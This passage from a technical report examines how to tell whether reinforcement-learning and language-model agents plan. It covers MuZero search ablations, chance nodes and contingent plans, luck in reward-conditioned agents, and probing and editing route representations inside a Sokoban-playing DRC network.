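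A planner can also deviate from its plan even when the plan was recorded accurately. MuZero searches again before every move, and the new search may select a different route. Some of the remaining 13% of cases may be such changes of plan, and others may be mistakes by the predictor.

The experiment also leaves open whether a simulation would have predicted MuZero better than its own plan did, because the researchers read plans only from the explicit planners and ran simulations only for the other two agents. They had practical reasons for this, since simulating a planner for five steps means running its search at every simulated step, which needs a model that stays accurate twice as far ahead.

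### Prediction with a poor world model

Accurate world models are often unavailable, so Chung and colleagues repeated the experiment in three harder settings. In the first, they made part of the world model much smaller. The small model lost track of the blue tile and predicted that a box could pass through a wall. In the second, the environment replaced the agent's action with a no-operation 25% of the time. The model was deterministic and the search had no branches for chance, so neither could represent this randomness. In the third, the display showed the agent's character up to one cell away from its true position.

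In general, a poor model hurt action prediction less when the prediction used the planners' own plans than when it used simulations of DRC and IMPALA. The researchers suggest that a plan can be useful even if it doesn't depict the future accurately, since MuZero's search depends mainly on predicted rewards and values. A simulated agent, however, may face a garbled position unlike anything in its training and respond in ways it never would in the real game. Results for the blue tile were mixed, since a poor model often fails to predict the event at all.

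Another likely reason, which bears more directly on planning, is that a fault in a planner's model affects both its plan and its action. If MuZero's model lets boxes pass through walls, MuZero may push a box against a wall, and its plan will show that push. The same fault in a model of IMPALA's surroundings has no effect on IMPALA.

An experimenter could turn this into a test by introducing a specific error into a trained agent's model and checking whether its behaviour follows the error. In the poor-model experiments, the researchers instead trained new agents for each setting, with only one agent of each type. All the agents played badly in the setting with the misleading display.

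### How much does the search change?

MuZero acts on its search, and *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) measures how much difference that search makes. MuZero can use deep search to set the targets its networks learn from, to choose actions during training, and to choose actions after training. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues switched these uses on and off across eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, Sokoban and a small version of Go. In their scores, 0% is the performance of an untrained network and 100% is that of the full MuZero.

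| Deep search for learning targets | Search for acting in training | Search for acting afterwards | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 46.7% |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| No | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from search during training. An agent that had trained with search and then acted on its prior alone kept about nine tenths of the performance. Search before acting helped strongly only in Go and in Acrobot, a task where the agent swings up a jointed pendulum. Schrittwieser and colleagues had found something similar in Atari, where MuZero played well from the prior alone, but in Go it kept improving with searches far longer than those it had trained with.

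These scores are averages, so they don't show whether search changed a particular move. A researcher could check by comparing the move chosen by search with the move that had the highest prior probability at each step. Where the two match, MuZero still plans by the definition used here, since it acts on its evaluation. But it would have made the same move without search, so a display of the plan explains less than it seems to.

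More search sometimes lowered scores. With 625 simulations per move, the median score fell by 4.7 percentage points. A simpler search that tries every action in turn and ignores the prior did very badly, even with a perfect simulator. Hamrick and colleagues attribute this to the value estimates, which are least reliable for actions the agent rarely takes. When an explanation contrasts the chosen route with a rejected one, the predicted reward of the rejected route may therefore be badly wrong, though it can still be the agent's own reason for rejecting that route.

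The survey *World Models* (2026) says that search at the moment of choice helps agents adapt to unfamiliar states. The 2020 experiments by Hamrick and colleagues give this claim limited support. When the researchers moved agents to new mazes in a simplified *Ms. Pacman*, search with the learned model helped only slightly. Search with a perfect simulator helped more, but the agents still did much worse than ones trained directly on the new mazes. A planner at a closed road may therefore search for another route and still choose badly, because its stored values suit the old roads.

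Two robotics-style experiments show how much the benefit of computing futures depends on how the agent evaluates them. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) used a world model to choose among a robot policy's proposed action sequences, and raised average success over five tasks by about 15%. In *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026), a system generated 16 candidate sequences at each of 64 decision points and picked one with a learned value estimate. It succeeded 51.6% of the time, against 50.2% for a random pick and 59.4% for a pick made with knowledge of the outcomes. The system formed futures, evaluated them and acted on the evaluation, but its advantage over random choice was within the margin of error.

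### Changing what the agent imagines

Recent language-model agents also generate futures before they act. In *Imagine-then-Plan*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) have an agent decide how many steps to look ahead, imagine those steps in a text-based world model, and reflect on the result before choosing an action. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, the untrained version built on Qwen2.5-7B completed 35.7% of tasks, against 17.1% for a standard method without lookahead. The trained version reached 85.1%, but a competing method that learned to predict the environment in training and didn't imagine futures before acting reached 82.8%. As with MuZero, much of the benefit of prediction seems to be available without rollouts before each action.

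Comparisons like this can't show whether an agent uses the content of what it imagines, since the extra steps might help in some other way. *Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) tests this directly. Its agent, Agima, proposes an action, generates an image of the result, proposes the next action from that image, and so on. In the main test, it made five moves before it saw the real environment again. The researchers replaced the generated images with blank ones, the last real image, or correct images of what the proposed actions would do. They also trained a version that imagined nothing, using the same starting model and task data.

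| Images between actions | Sokoban | Pacman | Maze | Block pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (separately trained) | 2% | 1% | 23% | 1% |
| Agima's own | 40% | 37% | 40% | 18% |
| Blank | 1% | 0% | 8% | 1% |
| Last real image | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Correct images | 43% | 81% | 69% | 47% |

Blank images might have hurt performance only because Agima had never trained with them. Unfamiliarity is less likely to explain the gain from correct images, which changed only the accuracy of the content, so Agima clearly uses what its images show.

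Passing this test doesn't show that Agima was planning. It imagined a single line of moves and used each image in place of a real observation. A reactive agent that could see the board only through generated images would also pass, because it would need them to know where the boxes were.

Other versions of Agima come closer to planning by imagining alternatives. Comparing two complete plans raised success from 22% to 60% on Sokoban levels with two boxes and a hidden trap, but didn't help on levels with four boxes. After further training with rewards for solved puzzles, the agent imagined one plan and tried another only if the first seemed to fail, which the examples hadn't shown it doing. Among cases where the agent imagined a second plan, the share in which the first had failed rose from 32% before this training to 100% afterwards. The agent's evaluation of a plan thus appears to control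 whether it keeps looking. A more direct test would be to swap the imagined outcomes of two plans and see whether the agent changes its choice.

Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) altered the training instead. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, they rewarded a language model for predicting what it would observe after an action, then tested it on ALFWorld. They trained some models on the true next observations, others on observations taken from unrelated moments, and a third group with rewards given by coin flip. Before this training, the model completed 11% of attempts and predicted correctly 46% of the time. Training on true observations raised completion to 37% and prediction accuracy to 57%. With mismatched observations, accuracy fell to 27%, but the model still completed 35% of attempts. The coin-flip group completed 30%.

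Most of the improvement didn't come from better knowledge of the environment. All the trained models weighed alternative actions more often and got stuck in loops less. In one attempt, a model trained on mismatched observations wrote that heating an apple in the microwave wouldn't work, then did it anyway and succeeded. The written prediction was a reason not to take the action, so it can't explain why the model took it.

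The results for Agima and ALFWorld are compatible. Agima relied only on its images between real observations, so false images left it lost. The ALFWorld agents saw a real observation after every action and could manage despite poor predictions. Whether an agent depends on an imagined future may therefore vary with how much it can see.

### Planners that pursue impossible states

Some planners imagine a state worth reaching and then look for actions that lead there. In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) study what happens when that state is unreachable. Learned models inevitably propose some unreachable targets, and a planner that accepts them may pursue one. Zhao (2025), in the thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, calls this delusional planning and separates permanently infeasible targets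 from temporarily infeasible ones. At the fork, a cell inside a solid wall would be permanently infeasible, while the reward on the left would be infeasible for the rest of the attempt once the agent had turned right.

Suppose a planner repeatedly walks into a wall because it imagines itself inside the wall, next to a large reward. An accurate simulation would predict this behaviour but leave out the reason for it, as with the searching agent that heads for a reward somebody has removed. An explanation method chosen purely for predictive accuracy would keep the simulation and so fail to explain why the planner walks into the wall.

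Zhao and colleagues' remedy also provides evidence that such targets guide behaviour. They train a separate evaluator on the agent's experience and the targets it generates, so that it can estimate whether a target is reachable. The planner can then reject unreachable targets without any change to the agent or its target generator. In controlled experiments, this greatly reduced delusional behaviour and improved performance. Since the remedy worked by filtering targets, the agents had probably been acting on them.

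## Plans when outcomes depend on chance

In the corridor and at the fork, each move has only one possible result, so an agent could know its whole route before setting off. Now suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 6 or enter a hall with two doors. One door hides a reward of 10 and the other hides nothing, with each door equally likely to have the reward. Once the agent is in the hall, a lamp lights over the door with the reward, and the agent sees it before choosing a door. There is no discounting.

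### Sequences, contingent plans and policies

A *fixed action sequence* is a list of actions that the agent carries out in order, whatever happens along the way. "Enter the hall, open the left door" wins 10 half the time, so it is worth 5 on average, as is the same sequence with the right door. An agent that compares only fixed sequences therefore takes the guaranteed 6.

A *contingent plan* says what to do for each way that chance may turn out. "Enter the hall, then open whichever door is lit" always wins 10, so an agent that considers contingent plans enters. In symbols, with $c$ for the lamp, $a$ for the door and $r$ for the reward,

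$$\max_a \sum_c P(c)\,r(c,a) = 5 \qquad\text{but}\qquad \sum_c P(c)\,\max_a r(c,a) = 10$$

The fixed sequence must use the same door for both lamps, while the contingent plan uses the best door for each lamp, and its value is the average over the two lamps.

A policy for this task needs three entries, which are the same as the contingent plan's instructions: enter at the start, open left under the left lamp, and open right under the right lamp. Anyone can turn a policy into a contingent plan by following it through every chance outcome, and can store a finished contingent plan as a table of responses to what has happened so far. A table agent trained by Q-learning has a value of 10 for entering and 6 for the sure reward, so it enters and opens the lit door, as a planner would. But at the start it has no entry that links the value 10 to either lamp.

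*Variance decompositions for extensive-form games* (Cloud and Laber, 2020) distinguishes a player who randomly draws a complete plan before the game from one who randomly draws each action when it is time to act. If players remember everything they have seen and done, both methods can produce the same probabilities of play, so here too an observer can't tell from the moves whether the player settled them in advance.

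Language-model agents sometimes write fixed sequences for situations that call for contingent plans. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had to find a coin in a nine-room building without a map. "Aggressive" agents assumed a value for every unknown connection and planned all the way to the coin, while "conservative" agents planned only as far as they had observed. The two strategies solved similar shares of the tasks, but the aggressive agents failed more often along the way. Aggressive agents that received statistics about the layout needed about 40% fewer calls to the model than the conservative agents. Some of this reduction may come from the extra information, since the conservative agents never received the statistics.

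The aggressive agents treated the statistics almost as facts. A connection that exists 83% of the time may appear in a plan with no sign that it is missing the other 17%. Many tests of planning in language models would miss this. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) uses only deterministic tasks in which the agent can see everything, and the 4,209 cases in *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) don't model the likelihood of different outcomes.

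### When actions don't affect outcomes

The value of a state under the best possible behaviour satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big\{ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') \Big\}$$

If the probability of each next state is the same whatever the agent does, the sum over next states is equal for all actions. The best action is then the one with the highest immediate reward $R(s,a)$, and looking further ahead can't change the choice. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) use this argument in *Predicting vs. Acting* to show that planning is unnecessary in such an environment. A simulator can still generate a detailed future for the agent, but that future gives no reason to prefer one action to another.

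The usefulness of planning depends more on how much an agent can influence outcomes than on the amount of randomness, to which Li and colleagues tie it. A passenger on a train with a fixed route has nothing to plan, although there is no randomness. Backgammon involves dice on every turn, but players still have plenty to plan because each move changes which rolls will be good.

An agent can also make its future easier to plan by behaving predictably. Li and colleagues suggest that chat models do this. They sampled 100 answers to each prompt from a model trained on human feedback. On average, the most common ten-word phrase appeared in about 60% of the answers. They think such phrases serve as a blueprint for the rest of the text. The repetition is consistent with that, but a habit of using stock phrases would also produce it.

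### A route that usually fails

This example and the next are this report's own calculations. Suppose a tool displays a ten-step route, and each step succeeds with probability 0.8. Otherwise the agent slips into a neighbouring cell. If slips are independent, the chance of completing the route without one is

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$$

The agent therefore follows the whole route in only 10.7% of attempts, and in about half of them it slips within the first three steps. Each step would have to succeed about 99% of the time for the agent to follow the whole route in 90% of attempts.

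A planner with a perfect model of the slips leaves the route in 89.3% of attempts, and so does a table agent with the same policy, so leaving the route isn't evidence of whether an agent had a plan. Scoring displayed plans by whether the agent completes them exactly has a similar problem, since even a faithful record of a planner's intentions would match only 10.7% of the time. It would be fairer to check whether the agent chose the planned action in each cell of the route that it reached.

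If the agent slips and then finds its way back, it can't be blindly replaying a recorded list of actions, because it would have carried on with the list from the wrong cell. But it might have a contingent plan that covers the slip, or it might have searched again from its new position or looked up a stored value for the cell it landed in. A table agent is likely to have good values for cells near the route, because it slipped into them many times during training. Noise can therefore give a reactive agent more practice at recovering, which also complicates tests of how agents adapt to change.

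### Two routes at 50% each

A belief map drawn before the agent enters the hall gives each door a weight of 0.5, much as the blackjack map spread its weight over several totals. The map would look the same for an agent that follows the lamp and for one that ignores it and opens a door at random. An observer who also records the lamp can separate the two with the law of total variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[X \mid C]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(X \mid C)\big]$$

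Here $X$ is 1 if the agent opens the left door and 0 if it opens the right one, and $C$ is the lamp that lights. $\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[X \mid C])$ measures how much the agent's average choice changes with the lamp. $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(X \mid C)]$ measures how much the choice still varies once the observer knows which lamp is lit.

| Agent | Opens left under left lamp | Opens left under right lamp | Variance due to lamp | Remaining variance |
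|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the lamp | 100% | 0% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Ignores the lamp | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Follows it 90% of the time | 90% | 10% | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The total is 0.25 in every row, which is why the map alone can't tell these agents apart.

The split doesn't show whether an agent is planning, either. An agent that follows the lamp may have compared the two doors, or it may have learned to open whichever door is lit. An agent that ignores the lamp may have a policy of opening each door with probability one half. If both doors hide a reward of 10, it could also be a planner that worked out both routes, found that they tied, and chose at random.

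The result also depends on which chance events the observer records. Suppose there is a second, independent lamp outside the hall, and the agent opens the left door exactly when the two lamps match. An observer who records only the lamp inside the hall will see the agent open each door half the time under either light. The variance due to the inside lamp is zero and the agent seems to act at random, even though the two lamps together determine its choice.

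Cloud and Laber applied the same law to poker profits, treating chance as an extra player whose "actions" are the dealt cards. In about 150,000 hands against the poker program DeepStack, the cards alone typically explained between 0% and 2% of the variance in a player's profit per hand. The remaining variance can't all be attributed to skill, because it includes the players' own random choices and the way those choices combine with the cards. Cloud and Laber point out that rock-paper-scissors has no chance player, yet the result is pure luck if somebody picks at random. Their poker figures also depend on a neural network that predicts profit from the cards, and they would be low if the network had learned little about the cards.

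### Averages and most likely futures

An average of possible futures can show something that never happens. In the hall, the average shows half a visit to each door, which doesn't occur in any single attempt. A map that shows only the doors also hides that the agent's choice depends on the lamp. Adding the lamp helps only if the map shows which door the agent opens for each lamp state.

A display of the single most likely future keeps the steps together, but it can make the outcome look more certain than it is. In the ten-step example, the most likely future is the route without slips. Any particular future with exactly one slip has a probability of only about 2.7%. The route without slips is therefore the best single route to show, but it will still differ from what happens in almost nine attempts out of ten. A rare disaster will never appear in such a display, even if the agent chose its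 action to avoid that disaster.

Language models have a version of this problem because they usually pick each word by sampling from probabilities. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) takes one answer from GPT-3.5, goes back to each word or word fragment, and samples other ways the text could have continued. At some points, a different choice changed the outcome. The model's uncertainty was much more erratic partway through an answer than its confident final answers suggested.

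### Luck in futures selected for high reward

Suppose one action has a 1% chance of yielding a reward of 100 and otherwise yields nothing, while another always yields 10. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to show how selecting for high reward goes wrong. The risky action yields 1 on average, so the safe one is ten times better. But over 100 attempts, the risky action has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If it does, a tool that displays the best recorded attempt would show the risky action leading to 100.

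Some agents, such as the *Decision Transformer*, choose their actions in a similar way. A Decision Transformer is trained on recorded attempts at a task. It learns to predict the next action from the situation and the total reward that the attempt went on to earn. The user then asks for a high total, and the agent produces the actions that tended to come before such totals. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that this method can fail however much data the agent has.

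In their example, the recorded attempts include three actions in equal numbers. A safe action always earns 1. A small gamble earns 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and a second gamble never earns exactly 1. Of the attempts that earned 1, two thirds therefore used the safe action and one third used the small gamble. An agent that is asked for a reward of 1 copies these proportions and earns, on average,

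$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

*Skill or Luck?* (2024) accounts for such wins by treating the environment's randomness as the actions of an imaginary second agent and splitting the reward into a part due to the real agent and a part due to luck. The small gamble has an average reward of −2.5, so when it yields 1, luck has contributed 3.5.

Paster and colleagues also prove when asking for a result works. With unlimited data, the agent reliably achieves a result $z$ if and only if

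$$p(s_t \mid s_0,a_0,\ldots,a_{t-1},\, I(\tau)=z) = p(s_t \mid s_0,a_0,\ldots,a_{t-1})$$

where $I(\tau)$ is the result of attempt $\tau$. In words, selecting the attempts that ended in $z$ must not change how often each chance event occurs. The small gamble breaks this condition, since it wins every time in the selected attempts and half the time in reality. The same comparison could serve as a check on explanations. If the dice in a displayed future are much kinder than the dice in all attempts with the same actions, the display has selected for luck.

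Paster and colleagues propose a remedy, ESPER, which groups recorded attempts so that an attempt's group doesn't help predict how chance turned out. It then labels each attempt with its group's average reward and trains the agent on these labels instead of the actual rewards. They compared it with a Decision Transformer and with CQL, a method that learns action values. The best possible average score on each task is 1.

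| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, against an opponent who plays partly at random | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048, a puzzle with random new tiles | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Yang and colleagues object that two very different behaviours can have the same average reward, in which case the agent may blend them. Their method describes each attempt with a learned summary, trained to carry no information about chance events beyond what the past and the current action already reveal. The agent can then optimise what it controls while averaging over chance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still lists near-deterministic environments among the conditions under which asking for a high reward recovers the best policy.

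However, an agent that displays a lucky future isn't necessarily reactive. A basic Decision Transformer maps a situation and a requested total reward to an action without comparing futures. A *diffusion planner* generates many candidate futures, scores them, and carries out the first action of the best one. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026) warns that the highest-scoring candidate may begin with a step that the agent can't carry out. If the candidates also differ in luck, the agent will tend to choose lucky ones. It is still planning, though badly, because it chooses its action by comparing futures.

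### Chance nodes in a search tree

The original MuZero's model predicts one result for each action, which can mislead its search when outcomes depend on chance. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) examines this problem in a small task involving bears. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that an agent can stay at home for a reward of 0.7 or enter a wood, where it is equally likely to meet a tame bear or a dangerous one. It has learned to hug tame bears, which earns 1, and to walk away from dangerous ones, which earns 0. Entering the wood earns 0.5 on average, so the agent should stay at home.

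In the agent's experience, however, every hug followed a meeting with a tame bear. A model that predicts rewards from actions alone learns that "enter, then hug" earns 1. A search with this model favors entering, because it treats the hug as a choice the agent can make before it knows which bear it will meet. MuZero still did surprisingly well in such tasks, partly because its prior makes the search less likely to try the misleading action when the agent doesn't usually take it.

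Antonoglou and colleagues (2022), in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, introduced Stochastic MuZero, which separates the agent's choices from chance. Schrittwieser (2022), in a blog post with the same title, explains the design using *afterstates*. In backgammon, an afterstate is the board after a player has moved but before the next roll of the dice. The search tree alternates between two kinds of node:

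- At a *decision node*, the search picks an action with a score like the original MuZero's.
- At a *chance node*, which represents an afterstate, it samples an outcome according to the predicted probabilities.

In the hall example, entering leads to a chance node with one branch for each lamp. Each branch leads to a decision node, where the search can favour the lit door. With enough simulations and an accurate model, the value of entering approaches 10. The agent has formed a contingent plan, and an explainer can read it from the tree.

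Stochastic MuZero learns the possible chance outcomes without being given them. In backgammon it learned 21, the number of distinct rolls of two dice. In Go, which involves no chance, its model collapsed to a single outcome. It strongly outperformed the original MuZero at 2048, where *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) reports its average score as about 510,000 points. Later systems, including one in *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026), use the same alternating tree.

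Chance nodes add branches to the search tree, so the same number of simulations doesn't reach as deep. Simulations can also miss rare events. If 50 simulations pass through one backgammon move, there is about a one in four chance that none of them samples a double six. A tool that displays only the most visited line through the tree makes a contingent plan look like a fixed sequence. A better display would show the main chance outcomes and the agent's reply to each.

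### Branches that exist before the chance event

We can tell from Stochastic MuZero's code that it plans for chance events. If nobody can read a network's workings, an experimenter needs to find representations of separate branches before the chance event occurs, alter one, and see whether the agent's present action changes in the direction the evaluation predicts.

Suppose a planner is choosing between the sure 6 and the hall, and it represents a branch for each lamp, each worth 10. The experimenter lowers the value of the left-lamp branch to $x$. Entering is now worth $(10 + x)/2$, which is less than 6 when $x$ is below 2. This gives several predictions:

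- If the experimenter lowers one branch to 4, the agent should still enter, because entering is worth 7.
- If the experimenter lowers both branches to 4, it should take the 6.
- If the experimenter lowers only the left-lamp branch, to 0, it should also take the 6. But if the experimenter then reduces the represented probability of the left lamp to 30%, entering is worth 7 and the agent should enter again.

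General damage to the network might also stop the agent from entering, but it would be unlikely to produce this whole pattern.

Altering a branch after the lamp has lit can reveal only how the agent picks a door. At the start, a table agent has a single value of 10 for entering. Lowering this value would change its choice, but the experimenter can't lower it for the left lamp alone because the value isn't divided by lamp.

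An agent with a successor representation, which stores expected future visits much as belief maps do, is harder to tell from a planner. It could store how often it expects to open each door under each lamp and multiply these figures by the rewards. It would then pass all the tests above without working out a course of action. The experimenter could detect this by swapping the contents of the two doors in the left-lamp branch, so that the unlit door holds the 10. A planner would work out that it should now open the unlit door in that branch, and would still enter. The other agent's stored visits are still based on opening the lit door, so its value for entering would fall to 5 and it would take the 6.

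Studies looking for branches in language models have mostly looked for alternative answers in tasks without chance. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to find paths through graphs that contained two correct paths and a decoy. Before a model trained in the standard way produced its answer, its internal activity shared 7.6 times as much information with the correct path it didn't use as with the decoy. On longer paths, the ratio was only 1.45. The researchers didn't alter this information to see whether the answer changed, so the unused path may have had no effect on it.

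In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) lists altering a represented future as one of four kinds of evidence, but hasn't yet tried it. The experiments so far have tested whether a probe can find the unchosen route in Gemma-4-31B-it, an open-weight Google model, as it chooses between two branches of a graph. The first target was too easy to guess because the unchosen route always ended at the smallest reward in the prompt, so a probe could have succeeded by finding the smallest number. When the target was a state in the middle of the route, the probe was right about both members of a matched pair only 2.0% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used simple features of the text and the model's choice.

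A later version removed some of the clues a probe could exploit, and accuracy was 52.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. Sion doesn't conclude that the model lacks such representations, since a different probe might find them.

An experiment in *What's the plan?* (2026) comes closer to the alteration test. Steering a model towards a later noun that begins with a consonant made it use "a" more often and "an" less often before the noun. But the task had no chance event, and the model didn't have to weigh one branch against another.

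## Plans found and edited inside game-playing networks

MuZero's plans are easy to find because its program builds a search tree before every move. A network not designed to search might also plan before it moves, but its plan would exist only as a pattern of activity. Researchers then have to guess the plan's form, find it, and check that changing it changes the agent's behaviour.

Researchers have found and edited plans most thoroughly in DRC, the agent without a world model from Chung and colleagues' prediction experiment. DRC plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

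### More time to think

DRC stands for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. The layers update these numbers in turn, mostly using the numbers at neighbouring squares. Before each move, the agent makes three passes through all three layers, called *ticks*. The DRC agent that Bush and colleagues trained solved 97.3% of levels it had never seen.

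DRC's behaviour gave the first hint that it plans. If an experimenter makes the agent stand still at the start of a level, it gets extra ticks but no new information, and it then solves more levels. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) cites a gain of 4.7% when the network processed the opening position ten times. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that extra time helps most on levels with long solutions and on levels where short-sighted first pushes cause trouble. The benefit didn't depend on how many positions the standard search algorithm A* had to examine, so if the network searches, it probably does so differently.

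Bush and colleagues built levels to test this more directly. A box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target earns a quick reward but permanently blocks the corridor. When the corridor was 2 squares long, the agent solved at least half the levels without extra time. For corridors of 6, 10 and 14 squares, it needed to stand still for one, two and three extra steps, respectively, to solve that many.

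A search that works back from the far end of the corridor would produce this pattern. But a network that had only learned never to block a corridor with a box in it would also take longer to respond to a distant box if information spread through the network gradually. The result is good evidence that the agent works something out when it chooses, but it doesn't show that what it works out is a plan.

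### Reading the routes

Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning network would track two facts about each square. These are whether the agent will step onto the square later in the level, and from which direction, and whether it will push a box off the square, and in which direction. Each fact has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct values come from recordings of what the agent went on to do.

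The researchers trained linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums, to read these values from the network's activity. The smallest probe used only the 32 numbers at one square and had 160 adjustable weights. For comparison, they trained similar probes on the board itself. They gave each probe a score from 0 to 1 for each value, penalising both misses and false alarms, and averaged the five scores so that "never" would not dominate the result.

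| What the probe predicts | What it sees | Network's activity (best layer) | Board only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushes | One square | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Box pushes | Nine squares | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Agent's steps | One square | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent's steps | Nine squares | 0.90 | 0.46 |

The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form routes from particular boxes to particular targets. This supports the first condition for planning, that the agent forms plans. The routes often contain mistakes, such as a missing arrow, but most of these mistakes disappear within a few moves.

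The researchers also tested a more obvious guess, that the network stores its next actions in order. Probes for the next ten actions took an entire layer as input and had 10,240 weights, but they did only slightly better than probes that took the board as input. The network therefore seems to store where each box should go, but not a full schedule of moves. An explanation tool that turned the arrows into a numbered list of moves would add an order that nobody has found in the network.

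### Signs of revision

When the agent stood still for five steps, it got 15 extra ticks. Across 1,000 levels, the probes' predictions steadily came to match what the agent later did more closely during those ticks. This shows that the network was settling on a route, though not necessarily a better one. The agent also solves more levels when given extra time, which suggests that the route often does improve. In training, the agent began to benefit from extra time at about the point when the probes could first read its routes well.

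The drawings also suggest how the network builds its routes. Arrows spread forward from boxes and backward from targets until they meet, and several routes can grow at once. In one level, the first route took a box down a short corridor where the agent could never have got behind it to push. Within a few ticks, the arrows showed a longer route. In other levels, the arrows first sent two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them.

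The researchers also changed some levels while the agent was playing. When they added a wall across a planned route, the arrows shifted to a detour. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows shifted to it in only some levels. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop searching for better ones.

These examples are the study's main evidence for the second condition, that the agent evaluates its plans. The evidence is qualitative and comes from hand-built levels, and the researchers present it that way. The drawings show better routes replacing bad ones, but not what caused the change or how often it happens.

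### Sending the agent the long way round

To test the third condition, that plans influence behaviour, Bush and colleagues edited the routes. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. The agent chose where to walk in half the levels and where to push a box in the other half.

Each probe had learned a pattern of 32 numbers for each value. The researchers added the "never" pattern to the network's memory at squares on the short route. They also added the pattern for a direction at one square, to start the agent or the box along the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made the same edits with random patterns of similar size.

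| Layer edited | Agent's route | Random patterns | Box's route | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs. The random patterns worked 33.7% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 32.7 points, so some of them worked quite often, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can send the agent the other way. The effect is clear for the agent's own route, but modest for box routes in the first layer.

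Bush and colleagues found similar representations in two DRC agents with different numbers of layers and ticks, and in a plain 24-block network with no memory between moves. In the plain network, representations of the box routes became clearer up to about the tenth block, and those of the agent's own route up to about the sixteenth, as if the network computed the box routes first.

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) reports a partial replication of the Sokoban study by a team of AI agents, which was given the trained network and the research question but not the findings or internet access. On average, the team recovered 8.33 of the study's 11 main findings. It did best on probing and less well on interventions, and it did not discover the network's search from both ends. The replication adds only a little support for the original findings, because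 Chung worked on both studies and the language models may have seen the original paper in training.

### How one network builds a route

Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed the *channels* of a similar DRC network. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. A channel is one of those numbers taken across all the squares, so the network has 96 channels. Of these, 59 hold parts of routes. A typical one is active wherever the agent will push a box to the right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, the later push is stored in a long-term channel until the first is over.

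To check the labels, the researchers stopped the route channels from carrying information from one move to the next, while still letting them respond to the current board. The number of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 randomly chosen route channels.

By reading the network's weights, they worked out how it constructs a route:

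1. Some weights respond to boxes and targets by marking a short piece of route beside them.
2. Others extend each piece one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. Walls produce negative values, which the same weights pass back along the route. This erases a dead end and lets an alternative grow.
4. Where two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

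The third step is much better evidence of evaluation than the drawings. In one level, a route ran into a wall and the network backed out of it. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network kept the dead end and tried to continue the route through the wall. They made the same change at points in 512 levels where a route was fading next to a negative value. The change stopped the fading 85.1% of the time in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones.

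The network evaluates routes crudely, however. The agent loses a little reward with every move, so a shorter route is worth more, but the strength of a route in the network doesn't reflect its length. The network usually chooses the shorter route only because its two ends meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by giving the network two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and one 7, each missing two squares. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares instead of two, the network chose the shorter one.

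This still counts as planning, because the network forms routes, drops those that don't work and acts on one that does. But a tool's explanation that the agent took a route because it was the shortest would usually identify the route correctly and give the wrong reason for the choice.

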